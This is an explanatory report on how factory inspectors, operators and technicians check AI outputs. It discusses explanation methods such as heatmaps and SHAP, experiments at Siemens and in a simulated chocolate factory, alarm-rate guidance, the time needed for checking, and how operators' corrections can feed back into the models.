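Some models need no separate explanation because anyone can read their rules, such as a short list that rejects any casting with a pore wider than two millimetres. A neural network may contain millions of adjustable numbers, so engineers use a second method afterwards to explain its output, called a post-hoc explanation.

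A **heatmap** colours the areas of an image that mattered most to the output. One way to make it is to cover a small patch of the image with a grey square and run the program again. If covering the top left corner cuts the reject score from 0.83 to 0.30, that corner mattered a lot and gets a bright colour. Other methods use the network's internal values to calculate how strongly each area affects the result. An anomaly heatmap, which is simpler, colours each area by how much it differs from images of good parts.

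Different explanation methods can produce different heatmaps for the same AI output. In the preprint of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) compared three methods on a program that looks for lung lesions in X-rays. The heatmaps from their chosen method had an average correlation of 0.92 with those from a second method but only 0.63 with those from a third (1 is a perfect match). The researchers considered this similar enough, but a radiologist sees only one heatmap and can't know what another method would have highlighted.

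**Feature-importance scores** do the same job for readings such as vibration and temperature. Some rank the readings by how much they affect the model's outputs in general, and others explain a single output. SHAP, a widely used method for explaining single outputs, uses a technique from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it.

Suppose a program normally estimates a pump's chance of failing this month at 10%. High vibration alone would raise that to 40%, high temperature alone to 20%, and both together to 70%. Vibration adds 30 percentage points if counted first and 50 if counted after temperature, so SHAP assigns it the average, 40. Temperature gets the average of 10 and 30, which is 20. Together, the two values account for the full 60-point rise. Another method, LIME, builds a simple model that approximates the complicated one for cases similar to the one being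 explained.

These credits show how much each reading affected the program's output, not what is causing the pump's fault. If an overheating bearing also vibrates, the output may depend mostly on vibration, and temperature may get little credit even though heat is destroying the bearing.

A **counterfactual explanation** shows a version of the input that would have changed the output, such as the same casting without the dark spot. A **reference-based explanation** shows a comparable case, such as a good part or an earlier fault.

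### The Siemens experiment

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps on people who inspect products at work. They ran the experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in June and July 2021. The participants were manufacturing employees, quality engineers and team leaders, and had almost 14 years' experience on average.

Each participant judged 200 photographs of circuit boards by clicking "approve" or "reject" on a screen modelled on the factory's inspection software. Of the boards, 172 were sound and 28 had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. Participants had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board.

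They all saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and the AI's quality score, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly sound). The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either the score alone or the score with an anomaly heatmap laid over the picture. After exclusions, 22 people remained in the score-only group and 26 in the heatmap group.

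The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound boards a person approved and the share of defective boards they rejected. Someone who approved everything would be right on 86% of the boards but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The last row of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

| | AI alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
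|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right predictions that workers overrode | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong predictions that workers overrode | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Errors per 200 boards | 5 | about 13 | about 3 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). They didn't slow people down, since people with and without heatmaps typically took about five seconds a board.

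Without heatmaps, the workers' corrections made the AI's results less accurate. The AI was wrong on five boards, and the workers corrected about four of those, but they also overrode about 13 of its 195 right predictions. A score of 84 gave them nothing specific to check, so they had to inspect the whole board themselves and decide whether to trust their own judgment or the score.

With heatmaps, people overrode only about three right predictions. They also corrected more of the AI's mistakes, but only by about half a board per person. Most of the benefit therefore came from people overruling the AI less often when it was right. This is valuable to a factory, but people usually want oversight to catch the AI's errors.

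The preprint and the published version both say that workers without heatmaps were "3.6 times more likely" to overrule a correct prediction. The group averages were 6.5% without heatmaps and 1.4% with them, which makes workers without heatmaps about 4.6 times as likely to do so. The researchers seem to have reported the relative increase, which is the difference between the two rates divided by 1.4%. They did the same in a second experiment with radiologists, where they described the difference between 27.6% and 17.9% as "54.2%" more likely. The wording is defensible, but many readers will take 3.6 as the ratio.

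The figures for wrong predictions are based on only five mistakes, the same ones for every worker: three boards without defects that the AI had marked as defective and two defects that it had missed. The 96.9% is equivalent to 126 correct overrides out of 130, and the 86.4% to 95 out of 110. The results could have been quite different with five other mistakes that involved smaller defects or a misleading heatmap.

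The researchers excluded six people who ran out of time, five of them in the group without heatmaps, as well as one person who approved every board and one who did far worse than the rest of their group. With all 56 people included, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by about eight points, so the exclusions don't explain the main result. But defects were probably more common than in normal work, at 14% of the boards, and nobody worked a full shift.

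### The simulated chocolate factory

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) examines what happens when the highlight is wrong. Participants looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and decided whether any bar had a fault. The two experiments each had 30 people from a university participant pool in Dresden.

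Before each picture, a message stated that the AI had found the chocolate faulty or okay. In half of the trials with AI support, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty". People then had five seconds to answer while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when and how it would be wrong.

They could also separate two kinds of mistake that might occur together in a real system. The AI could give the wrong verdict, or give the right verdict but put the box around a sound bar when the fault was elsewhere. The table gives the results of the second experiment, which used only small fractures, the hardest fault to see.

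| What the AI did | Share of trials | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and marked it | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found a fault but marked a sound bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correctly passed a sound mould | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Rejected a sound mould and marked a bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. A box in the right place almost eliminated errors, while a misplaced one led people to pass more than half of the faulty moulds. The first experiment, which included easier faults, showed the same pattern with smaller effects. Errors fell from 19.3% to 5.0% when the box was in the right place and rose from 17.2% to 27.4% when it was misplaced.

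The eye tracking shows how this happened. When the box was misplaced, people looked at it but spent only 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there were no boxes. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials instead of 75%. Many evidently saw a sound bar inside the box and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm.

The operators checked the AI's explanation, found it wrong, and also rejected its verdict of "faulty", which was correct. If they had accepted the verdict without checking, they would have been right. This is a good reason to be wary of assuming that explanations are safe as long as people check them.

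Answering "okay" when the box surrounded a sound bar was also a reasonable guess. Such a box was equally likely to be a false alarm or a misplaced highlight, so the mould was faulty only half the time, and participants had five seconds to answer with 80 other bars to search. But they had no information about how often the boxes were wrong, and many may not have known that the AI could correctly judge a mould faulty and still highlight the wrong bar.

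Müller and colleagues cite about thirty years of research on visual cues with similar results. In one mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led readers to miss cancer elsewhere in the image. Incorrect cues also tend to do more damage when cues are usually reliable, because people have more reason to depend on them. Improving a heatmap from 80% to 98% accuracy could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

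### Why highlights helped in one place and misled in another

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Highlights also reduced errors in the second chocolate experiment, from 24.3% to 12.5% averaged over all trials. The harm from misplaced boxes is visible only because Müller and colleagues reported those trials separately. Senoner and colleagues divided their results by whether the AI's prediction was correct, but not by whether the heatmap was correct.

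Misplaced highlights may also have been rare at Siemens. The AI there learned only from 200 pictures of faultless boards, and its score and heatmap both came from comparing new boards with the faultless ones. A bright patch meant that part of the board looked unusual, which a worker could check against the reference picture. The heatmap was therefore close to evidence about the board, whereas a neural network's heatmap shows what influenced the network, which may be a shadow or a label.

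The same difference could explain why the Siemens workers were so good at catching the defects the AI missed. A heatmap has shades, so a defect too small to push the score below 90 might still have shown up as a warm patch. In the chocolate factory, the faults the AI missed had no box, and people overlooked half of them. This is a guess, because the published results don't describe the heatmaps for the two missed boards.

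The people and the task also differed. The Siemens workers knew the boards and had about ten seconds for each. The Dresden participants had about five seconds to find a tiny crack among 81 bars, and the box replaced a search they could hardly finish.

In Senoner and colleagues' second experiment, run in early 2024, 113 radiologists each judged 50 chest X-rays using a neural network's predictions, with or without heatmaps. Those with heatmaps followed the AI's correct predictions more often (82.1% against 72.4%) but overrode fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). The heatmaps seem to have made radiologists more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. They still raised balanced accuracy, mostly because correct predictions were far more common than wrong ones.

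Senoner and colleagues also mention an earlier medical study in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. Its participants had seen some deliberately biased AI, and the researchers suggest this made them trust the AI less. That seems likely. Real operators will also see some bad output from any system they use for years.

Siemens could test these explanations by repeating the study with a few defective boards whose heatmaps highlight a sound component, and counting how often experienced workers approve those boards. A plant about to buy an inspection system could run the same test on its own castings in an afternoon.

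Until then, a plant could make a rough estimate from the chocolate results. On moulds where the AI found the fault, a correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100, and a misplaced one caused about 25. If those effects stayed the same, boxes would reduce errors overall if more than about 45% were in the right place. They probably wouldn't stay the same, because people rely more on better cues. The estimate also counts all errors equally, while a plant may care more about one dangerous defect than about ten cosmetic ones.

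### Whether a person and an AI together beat the AI alone

The same experiments show whether a person working with the AI made better decisions than the AI alone. Senoner and colleagues also repeated the circuit-board task online with 430 people who had no experience of the work, some of whom worked without AI. The table gives balanced accuracy, except for the chocolate experiment, where it gives the share of correct answers.

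| People | No AI | Verdict or score only | With highlights | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 Siemens workers | Not tested | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| 430 online non-experts | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% | 95.6% |
| 113 radiologists | Not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| 30 participants, second chocolate experiment | Not tested | 75.7% | 87.5% | 80.0% |

In all four groups, people who saw only a verdict or a score did worse than the AI alone. With heatmaps, three of the groups did better than the AI. The AI greatly helped the fourth group, online non-experts, but even with heatmaps they stayed eight points below it, so a plant can't make up for a lack of experienced inspectors by adding explanations.

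The result was better for people without highlights in the first chocolate experiment, where the faults were easier to find. They were wrong in 14.3% of trials, while the AI's verdict was wrong in 20%. Müller and colleagues put the AI's reliability at 70%, but they counted a misplaced box as an error even when the verdict was right. They also report that people with only the verdict did no better than people who worked without any AI.

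The Siemens workers beat the AI by only 0.7 points, though 73% of those with heatmaps outperformed it. Their advantage came entirely from sound boards, of which the AI wrongly rejected three and the workers about one. Both correctly identified 93% of the defective boards.

But the workers and the AI missed different defects. Workers with heatmaps almost always caught the two that the AI had missed, so nearly all the defects they let through, about two per worker, must have been ones the AI had correctly flagged. Senoner and colleagues consider a missed defect more serious than a false reject, and by that standard, adding an experienced worker to the AI brought no benefit on average.

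If a worker wanted to approve a board with a low score, the software could send it to a second person instead of letting it through. Workers could still catch defects the AI missed, and the second check would recover many of the warnings lost when workers overrule the AI, though it would also mean rechecking some sound boards.

As an AI improves, a person checking it has less to add. The Siemens AI got 195 of 200 predictions right, so an inspector could correct only five errors and risked changing correct predictions to wrong ones. Inspection programs have probably improved since 2021. If one now makes a single mistake in 200, an inspector would have to be almost perfect to improve on its results, or review only the cases where the program is likely to be wrong.

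### What operators said in the EXPLAIN project

Between May 2022 and April 2025, the EXPLAIN Project developed explanations for industrial AI with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. It had eight use cases, including a pulp mill, a mine, a power station and an electronics factory. Over three rounds, the teams studied the operators' work, built prototypes and showed them to users.

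One of their main findings is that operators often see the AI and its explanation as one system. Designers know that separate pieces of software make the prediction and explain it, and that either can fail without the other. Seeing them as one can lead operators to treat a wrong box as proof of a wrong verdict, as many participants in the chocolate experiment seem to have done.

The EXPLAIN Project recommends evaluating the AI's performance and the accuracy of its explanations separately. A plant might find that the casting program rejects 97 of 100 known bad castings but highlights the actual defect on only 80 of them. An inspector who knows both numbers has a reason to keep looking when the highlighted patch seems fine. The screen could also show separate confidence levels for the verdict and the defect's location.

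Another difference is that operators at the project's sites thought in terms of causes, while feature-importance scores often reflect correlations. On a distillation column with fouled heating tubes, a program might list "steam valve 95% open" as the main reason for predicting poor purity, because a wide-open valve and poor purity tend to occur together. An operator who took the valve position as the cause and closed the valve would make the purity worse.

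At a power station run by the German company LEAG, operators tried a dashboard that detects unusual readings. They rated feature importance the most helpful part, because they could use it to direct a colleague in the field to the right place. Most also found it very helpful to see how a signal should have looked, a comparison they had to make by hand in their existing systems. They liked seeing similar past events too, especially with logbook entries recording what somebody had done about them. They wanted the AI to raise alerts but not to act, and preferred to open the dashboard when they needed it.

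A prototype showed operators of a flotation process, which separates minerals from crushed ore, a forecast with several kinds of explanation. They found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of the available models. Some had trouble with the shaded band that showed how uncertain the forecast was. Past cases helped, but the prototype drew old trends on top of current ones, which could be confusing.

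In circuit-board inspection, users valued a heatmap shown with a picture of a component that met the standard, a combination similar to what the Siemens workers had. The circuit-board users also suggested using strange explanations to find images that the model had analysed incorrectly, so that engineers could add them to the training set. Inspectors wanted to know which quality criterion a part had failed, who had labelled the training pictures and when the model had last been updated.

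In all three cases, operators mostly valued explanations that helped them examine the equipment, the part or the plant's history, and had less use for details about the model. This fits the experimental results, where highlights helped when they marked something people could judge by eye.

However, these are opinions about prototypes, and some of the partners who collected them were companies that develop such systems. The guidebook recommends a questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, with nine statements such as "The explanation was easy to understand". Operators could rate an explanation highly on most of these statements even if it put a neat red box around the wrong bar. The guidebook also advises combining surveys with observation and realistic tasks. A plant should include some tasks in which the AI or its explanation is wrong.

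### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

The power station's dashboard later gained explanations in ordinary sentences, which the project's developers expected to be useful. Language models can also let people ask questions about a plant's data. There has been little empirical work on this, as the earlier review of explainable AI for maintenance noted.

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard in an online experiment run between December 2025 and February 2026. The 134 participants were managers in manufacturing and related industries, mostly responsible for operations or production. They were not control-room operators or technicians, and the factory data were synthetic.

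Both groups had the same year of machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. One group explored the data through charts and filters, and the other asked a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Everyone completed three tasks of increasing complexity and rated their mental workload after each one. The researchers scored each answer as a share of the available points.

| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
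|---|---|---|
| Simple | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| Medium | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Complex | 47.0% | 50.2% |

Across the three tasks, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The chatbot was clearly ahead on the simple task, but not on the other two. People found it less demanding overall and finished the easier tasks faster with it, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Participants' self-rated data skills didn't reliably change the results.

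Figliè and colleagues had expected this pattern. A chatbot saves people the effort of finding a number, but for a complex decision they have to compare several numbers at once. A dashboard shows these side by side, while in a chat people have to scroll back or remember them. People also find it harder to see what a chatbot's answer is based on. The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's.

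The tasks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the change. A newer model would probably do much better on the complex task, where both groups lost about half the points. The experiment measured how well managers found and used information but didn't test whether they would notice a wrong answer.

The researchers recommend combining a chatbot for quick access with charts that let people verify its answers. A technician who asks why an alarm went off might read that vibration in the third bearing has been rising since Tuesday. If the answer includes the vibration curve and last month's curve for comparison, she can see within seconds whether that is true. She still has to go to the pump to check whether the sensor has come loose.

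## How checking AI fits into the working day

Workflow integration is how well using and checking the AI fits the time, tools, roles and routines of the job. For example, a technician who reads a chatbot's explanation of an alarm still has to walk to the pump to check it, and she needs time in her shift to do so.

This is different from usability, which is how easily people can carry out a task with a tool. Rahman, Billah and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centered AI Task Management System for Cognitive Load Reduction*, tested a prototype that helps plant managers create and prioritise tasks. Ten people, mostly supervisors, completed 93% of the set tasks in an average of 2.4 minutes each and gave the tool 4.4 out of 5 for satisfaction. These are good usability scores, but they come from a simulated environment, so they don't show whether a supervisor would have 2.4 minutes to spare while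 a production line is down.

Workflow integration is also different from adoption, which is whether a company has installed a system and people use it. Every worker in a warehouse may use the task software because they have to, even if it leaves them no time to report a damaged box properly.

### Six things to observe

An observer with a stopwatch and a notebook could record most of what matters.

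| Part of workflow integration | What to record | Sign of a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | Minutes from the AI's output to a settled judgement, including walking and paperwork | Checks get shorter as the shift gets busier |
| Number of alarms | Warnings per person per shift, from all systems together | People acknowledge warnings without looking at them |
| Switching between screens | Screens and logins needed for one check | People copy readings onto paper to compare them |
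| Who may stop production | Who stopped the line, whom they asked first and what happened to them afterwards | Operators have the authority but phone a manager before using it |
| What happens to a reported error | Days until someone replies, and whether anything changes | Operators stop reporting |
| Whether checking counts as work | Minutes for checking in the staffing plan and the production target | Checks come out of breaks or other tasks |

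Screen switching can make checking difficult because the information for one check may come from different machines and different times. *Data in Context*, a 2021 paper on how people reason about production faults, uses the example of a chocolate factory, where a problem in the unit that moulds the bars can reach the packaging machine 20 to 90 minutes later. An operator who wants to know why bars are jamming therefore needs the moulding temperature from earlier, preferably on the screen that shows the fault.

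### A shift with sixty minutes for checking

Suppose a maintenance technician works an eight-hour shift. Breaks, handover, setting up machines and routine repairs take 420 minutes, which leaves 60 for checking warnings from a predictive-maintenance system. Six warnings arrive per shift, two about real faults and four false. Each check takes ten minutes, with four spent walking there and back, four examining the machine and two recording the result. Time spent fixing any faults found is already included in the 420 minutes. If the number of false warnings doubled to eight, checking every warning would take 100 minutes, 40 more than the technician has.

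| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real warnings | 2 | 2 |
| False warnings | 4 | 8 |
| Minutes needed | 60 | 100 |
| Minutes available | 60 | 60 |
| Warnings she can check | 6 of 6 | 6 of 10 |
| Real faults she checks, if she chooses at random | 2 | 1.2 on average |

She would now leave at least one real fault unchecked in two shifts out of three. She could visit all ten machines if she spent six minutes on each, but walking and paperwork take six minutes per machine, so she would have no time to inspect them. If she stopped recording results, she could check seven machines and start on an eighth, but the engineers need those records to reduce the false warnings.

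A good technician would do better than chance by visiting neighbouring machines together or by knowing which sensors tend to be unreliable. But the plant was already short of time before the false warnings doubled. If warnings arrive at random and average six a shift, about 39% of shifts will have more than six.

An AI that monitors twice as many machines will raise about twice as many false alarms if its false-alarm rate stays the same. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model decides when to raise an alarm about a machine. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, it raised one false alarm and one redundant one. The researchers consider a 5% false-alarm rate significantly better than that of existing systems, but they expect more false alarms if the system runs for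 longer on healthy machines. Twenty tests are far too few to establish the rate, but at 5% per test, a plant that tests 80 healthy machines once a shift would average four false alarms a shift, and eight if it extended the system to 160 machines.

More production can have the same effect. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) describes a project to install more weaving machines, which would increase output but not inspection capacity. The researchers propose AI as the remedy. This could well work, provided that somebody has accounted for the time needed to check what the AI finds.

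The technician is 40 minutes short each shift, or one-twelfth of one person's time. Covering that time would cost little, but a plant can easily overlook it because no job description includes it. HSE (2001), the British safety regulator's method for assessing control-room staffing, requires that people who help with diagnosis and recovery have enough time to attend when needed. The method is designed for plant upsets, but a manager could apply the same requirement to normal operation.

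### What guidance on alarm rates covers

Process plants have had too many alarms for decades, and their engineers have published limits. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands, co-chairs of the committee behind a leading alarm management standard, give limits as hourly averages per operator, often measured over a month. They consider fewer than six alarms very likely acceptable, 12 about the most one person can manage, and more than 30 very likely too demanding. A British industry guide, EEMUA 191, sets a similar limit. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former safety inspector, the guide recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

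Many plants have had far more alarms than recommended. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. Those figures are old, and the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems*, came out in 2024.

The technician's ten warnings in eight hours come to 1.25 an hour, which is a light workload by these limits, but she can check only six of them because each check takes so long. Six alarms an hour take 12 minutes if the operator can deal with each one from her chair in two minutes, but they fill the whole hour if each needs a ten-minute walk. Dunn and Sands note that the complexity of the response affects their numbers. A plant that adds predictive maintenance should therefore measure how long responses take as well as how many alarms there are.

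Experiments have produced a higher limit. A consortium of operating companies and automation vendors commissioned Louisiana State University to test the guidance on a pipeline simulator. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that students responded no more slowly at ten alarms in ten minutes than at one, but significantly more slowly at 20. In later one-hour runs, alarms didn't really start to queue until they reached 30 in ten minutes, according to Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator*. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), a paper on pipeline control rooms, recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute, ten times the average in the British guide.

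The gap between the simulator results and Dunn and Sands's limits is smaller than it looks. An hour in a simulator shows how fast people can respond when alarms are their only job, while Dunn and Sands base their limits on what a person can sustain over a shift. The lower figure is safer for operators who also have to run a plant.

Operators can also be overloaded for short periods even when the average alarm rate is manageable. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, defines an alarm flood as a rate greater than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. According to Human Factors 101, the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as "high" priority, although many were only for information, and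 the operators missed the build-up of liquid that caused the explosion. An AI that reads the same sensors as the alarm system would probably add its own warnings during an alarm flood.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A prediction that a bearing will fail within three weeks doesn't meet this standard in a control room, since nobody has to act on it this hour. Dunn and Sands would call it an alert and put it on a separate list. This protects the control-room operator, but someone else must then have the job of reading the list.

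### Keeping the organisation in the loop

The technician can't hire a colleague, change the warning threshold or remove machines from the system. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that companies therefore have to keep the organisation in the loop as well as the human. He means that managers, teams and specialists should jointly organise how people use, question and change the AI.

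Herrmann draws on two cases of predictive maintenance. In the first, a German car manufacturer was introducing it in a chassis division with about 1,500 staff. During testing, the system produced many false warnings, and the plant operator had to inspect the machine on site for each one. In response, operators pooled the warnings and decided which were urgent. They had to document what they did, on top of starting and stopping the plant, supplying parts and doing basic repairs. The second case is a pump manufacturer's customer-service division, which monitors pumps at customers' sites.

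Herrmann draws on these cases and the wider literature to describe ten patterns, or ways of organising work with AI. In some, the AI is one person's tool, and in one it joins meetings as a teammate. Three deal most directly with who may correct the AI.

Managers at the car manufacturer considered letting only a few selected employees, called key users, adjust the warnings and assign the resulting work. They feared that staff would otherwise change the thresholds to give themselves fewer maintenance tasks. Plant operators objected that key users might be too removed from the particular machines, and interviewees worried that key users would be overburdened.

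In **team-led correction**, the people who run and repair a machine propose a change to the AI and can try it at once. Experienced operators, foremen and specialist workshops then look at past cases and decide whether to make the change permanent. Herrmann prefers this arrangement because it uses the most experience, but acknowledges that decisions may become informal and hard to trace, which managers could see as a loss of control.

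**Turning the AI's findings into rules.** The pump manufacturer already had software that warned when a reading crossed a fixed limit. It added machine learning to find unusual patterns that nobody had written a rule for. When the AI flags one, data analysts work out which readings caused it, and service technicians help judge whether it is a fault or something rare but harmless. If they understand the cause, they protect the customer's pump and add a new rule to the older software. The next time the pattern appears, that software can show which rule set off the warning. This takes extra work, but the staff feel in control, and each group learns something about the other's work.

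The pump case is the best argument for treating oversight as a group responsibility. The analyst knows which data were unusual and the technician knows what a pump does when a valve sticks, so neither could judge the warning well alone. The decision also affects other people. If an operator dismisses a warning, for example, the service team needs to understand why.

The argument is much weaker for decisions that can't wait, because a group has no time to discuss a casting that will be gone in four seconds. Sharing a duty can also mean that nobody performs it, the risk that Gaube and colleagues' exercise exposed in hiring. It probably makes sense for one named person to decide whether to stop the machine or pass the part, and for a group to decide on thresholds, staffing and retraining.

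Herrmann's evidence can't settle the matter. He conducted four in-depth interviews at the car manufacturer, only one of them with a plant operator, and he first published the two cases in 2020 and 2023. Several of his patterns describe arrangements that people had discussed but nobody had tried, and he writes that the patterns are "not empirically derived or substantiated". A company with enough similar lines could test two of the patterns by giving some lines key users and others a team, then comparing false warnings, missed faults and the time needed to correct a known error. It could also address the managers' fear fairly simply by recording who changed each threshold and restoring the old value after a week unless the team confirms the new one.

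### What operators and inspectors have reported since 2025

For *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis written with the automation company ABB, Öberg (2026) asked people in process industries about their screens, alarms and AI. The abstract mentions interviews with eight operators, but the list of participants includes only one operator and one operator leader, both from the pulp and paper industry. The others were designers, managers and project or technical leads.

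The operator's AI monitoring system was mostly reliable but could freeze when values diverged sharply, and the operator then had to step in by hand to keep the process running. The operator also thought the AI described the present and the past, whereas an operator's skill lies in seeing where a trend is heading. The operator leader said that operators' openness to AI is tied to their need to control and override its suggestions.

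Handover between shifts was another weak point. A change to a setting can take hours or several shifts to show its effect. The operator said staff mention such changes at handover and write them in the log, but the next shift can still miss them. An AI warning about a slow-developing problem could be missed the same way if one shift decides to "keep an eye on it" and the next doesn't know what to look for.

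The operator had learned where everything is on the screen, so was wary of screens that rearrange themselves and expected them to slow down the search for errors. The operator preferred a fixed alarm screen that suggests actions and shows what solved the problem last time. The power-station operators in the EXPLAIN project wanted something similar.

For quality inspection, the most detailed recent account comes from a factory in Turkey that makes kitchen hoods. In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) describe a cell they built, in which one robot moves a camera over each hood and another runs functional tests. The AI marks suspected defects on a screen and sounds an alert, and the operator decides whether to accept the hood. The operator can also start or stop the whole system with one button.

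The time to check a hood fell from 82 seconds to 61, and the number of operators at the station fell from three to one. On a standard workload questionnaire, operators reported significantly lower mental demand. In interviews, they mentioned less noise and physical effort, but several felt less directly engaged when robots took over part of the task, and they were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI. Ünal and colleagues were evaluating their own system and don't state how many operators they surveyed.

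Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the hood 82% less often during inspection, which is a benefit for workload but could be a problem for oversight. The defect detector was about 85% accurate. The researchers considered this acceptable for a pilot because an operator checks every region it flags, but that check catches only false alarms. If the detector misses a scratch, someone has to notice it unprompted, and operators now look at the hood far less. Most of the detector's errors were false alarms, so missed defects may be rare, but the published results don't compare how many got through before and after.

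Recent interviews with maintenance technicians are harder to find, and Herrmann's older cases remain the closest account of their work.

### One correction, from the line to the model

Suppose the casting inspector sees that the AI has rejected a sound part because of a smear of oil. Her correction has to get through six steps to improve the AI.

1. **She reports it.** If this takes three screens, she may simply pass the part. *Physical Annotation for Automated Optical Inspection* (2025) proposes that inspectors point at the place on the part itself to mark and classify a defect, which might be quicker, but this is still a concept.
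2. **The system keeps the evidence.** An engineer needs the photograph as well as the details that a good override log records.
3. **Someone decides whether she was right.** Inspectors disagree with one another, as *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* points out, and by now the casting may be on a lorry.
4. **An engineer chooses a remedy.** Retraining is only one possibility. The plant could wash the castings, or raise the threshold and risk passing faint cracks. At the hood factory, the engineers added lights and an anti-glare lens as well as new training pictures.
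5. **The plant collects enough examples and retrains the model.** One oily casting changes very little. Somebody has to find and label many more, and if the supplier controls the model, the plant may have to wait for the next version.
6. **The plant tests the new model, installs it and tells her.** The test should include old cracked castings, in case the model has learned to ignore cracks along with oil. If she hears nothing and keeps seeing the same mistake, she will reasonably stop reporting it.

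If each step succeeded four times out of five, only about a quarter of corrections would get all the way through, even though every department could say it handles most of what it receives.

In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would help with several of these steps. Inspectors would respond to alerts or pull up samples for spot checks, confirm or correct the AI's label, and add notes. A timeline would show when people overrode the AI, so an engineer could spot, for example, a cluster of corrections on damp mornings. The proposal, which nobody has yet tested on a production line, grew out of two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers who worried about losing human expertise.

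The spot checks matter because inspectors mostly correct the AI on parts it has rejected. A model retrained only on disputed rejects would learn to tell oil from defects but would learn nothing from the cracked parts it had passed.

This work is heaviest when a system is new. Defects are rare and specific to each plant, so the system has few examples to learn from, and experienced inspectors have to label them. If a plant sets its new production target on the day the AI arrives, it is counting on time that its inspectors will spend training the system.

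### Pace, monotony and autonomy

AI can make inspection both less tiring and more hurried. At the hood factory, cutting the time per hood from 82 seconds to 61 allows about 59 hoods an hour instead of 44. If the line speeds up accordingly, one person will deal with more hoods than three did before. However, the operators' ratings of time pressure fell, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.077). The robots had taken over the repetitive scanning, which is hard on the eyes.

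Operators' belief in their own ability to do the job stayed high, at 5.13 before the new cell and 4.95 with it. Their readiness to embrace new technology was moderate, and lower with the cell (2.88) than before it (3.18). Ünal and colleagues treat this as an acceptance issue that needs attention as operators get used to the system. Familiarity may help, but it is sensible to be cautious about handing quality decisions to a detector that is right 85% of the time. Improving the AI's accuracy on white hoods, where it mistook lit button icons for defects, would address that caution more convincingly.

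The researchers count the cut from three operators to one as a gain in resource efficiency, and an employer has reason to agree. They don't report what happened to the other two operators or whether those two answered the questionnaires. An operator who lost her job would describe the system very differently from one who stayed and found the work easier. The operator who stays also has fewer colleagues to talk to, and the test-graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops said that talking to coworkers was one of their needs.

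Herrmann describes how the remaining job could become monotonous. If a company assumes that nearly every AI warning is correct, the software can book the repair, assign the staff and order the parts, while one supervisor does little but approve each step for a whole series of machines. If the company expects false warnings, the operator investigates, consults others and proposes changes, which is more interesting work. Operators can therefore lose the most interesting part of their job as the AI improves, unless the company gives them something else worth doing.

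### Watching the people who watch the AI

Researchers increasingly study operators' bodies and behaviour as well as the equipment. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether behavioural data can help predict if operators will respond correctly to an alarm. Earlier studies it cites estimated control-room operators' workload from their eye movements, electrical brain activity and speech.

Eye tracking could help operators. If it shows that people on every shift overlook the same alarm, the display is probably at fault, and an engineer can move it. But a manager could use the same data to rank operators, which is the risk Mitchell and colleagues raised about monitoring overseers. Employees can't tell from the camera how the company plans to use the data, or whether those plans will change.

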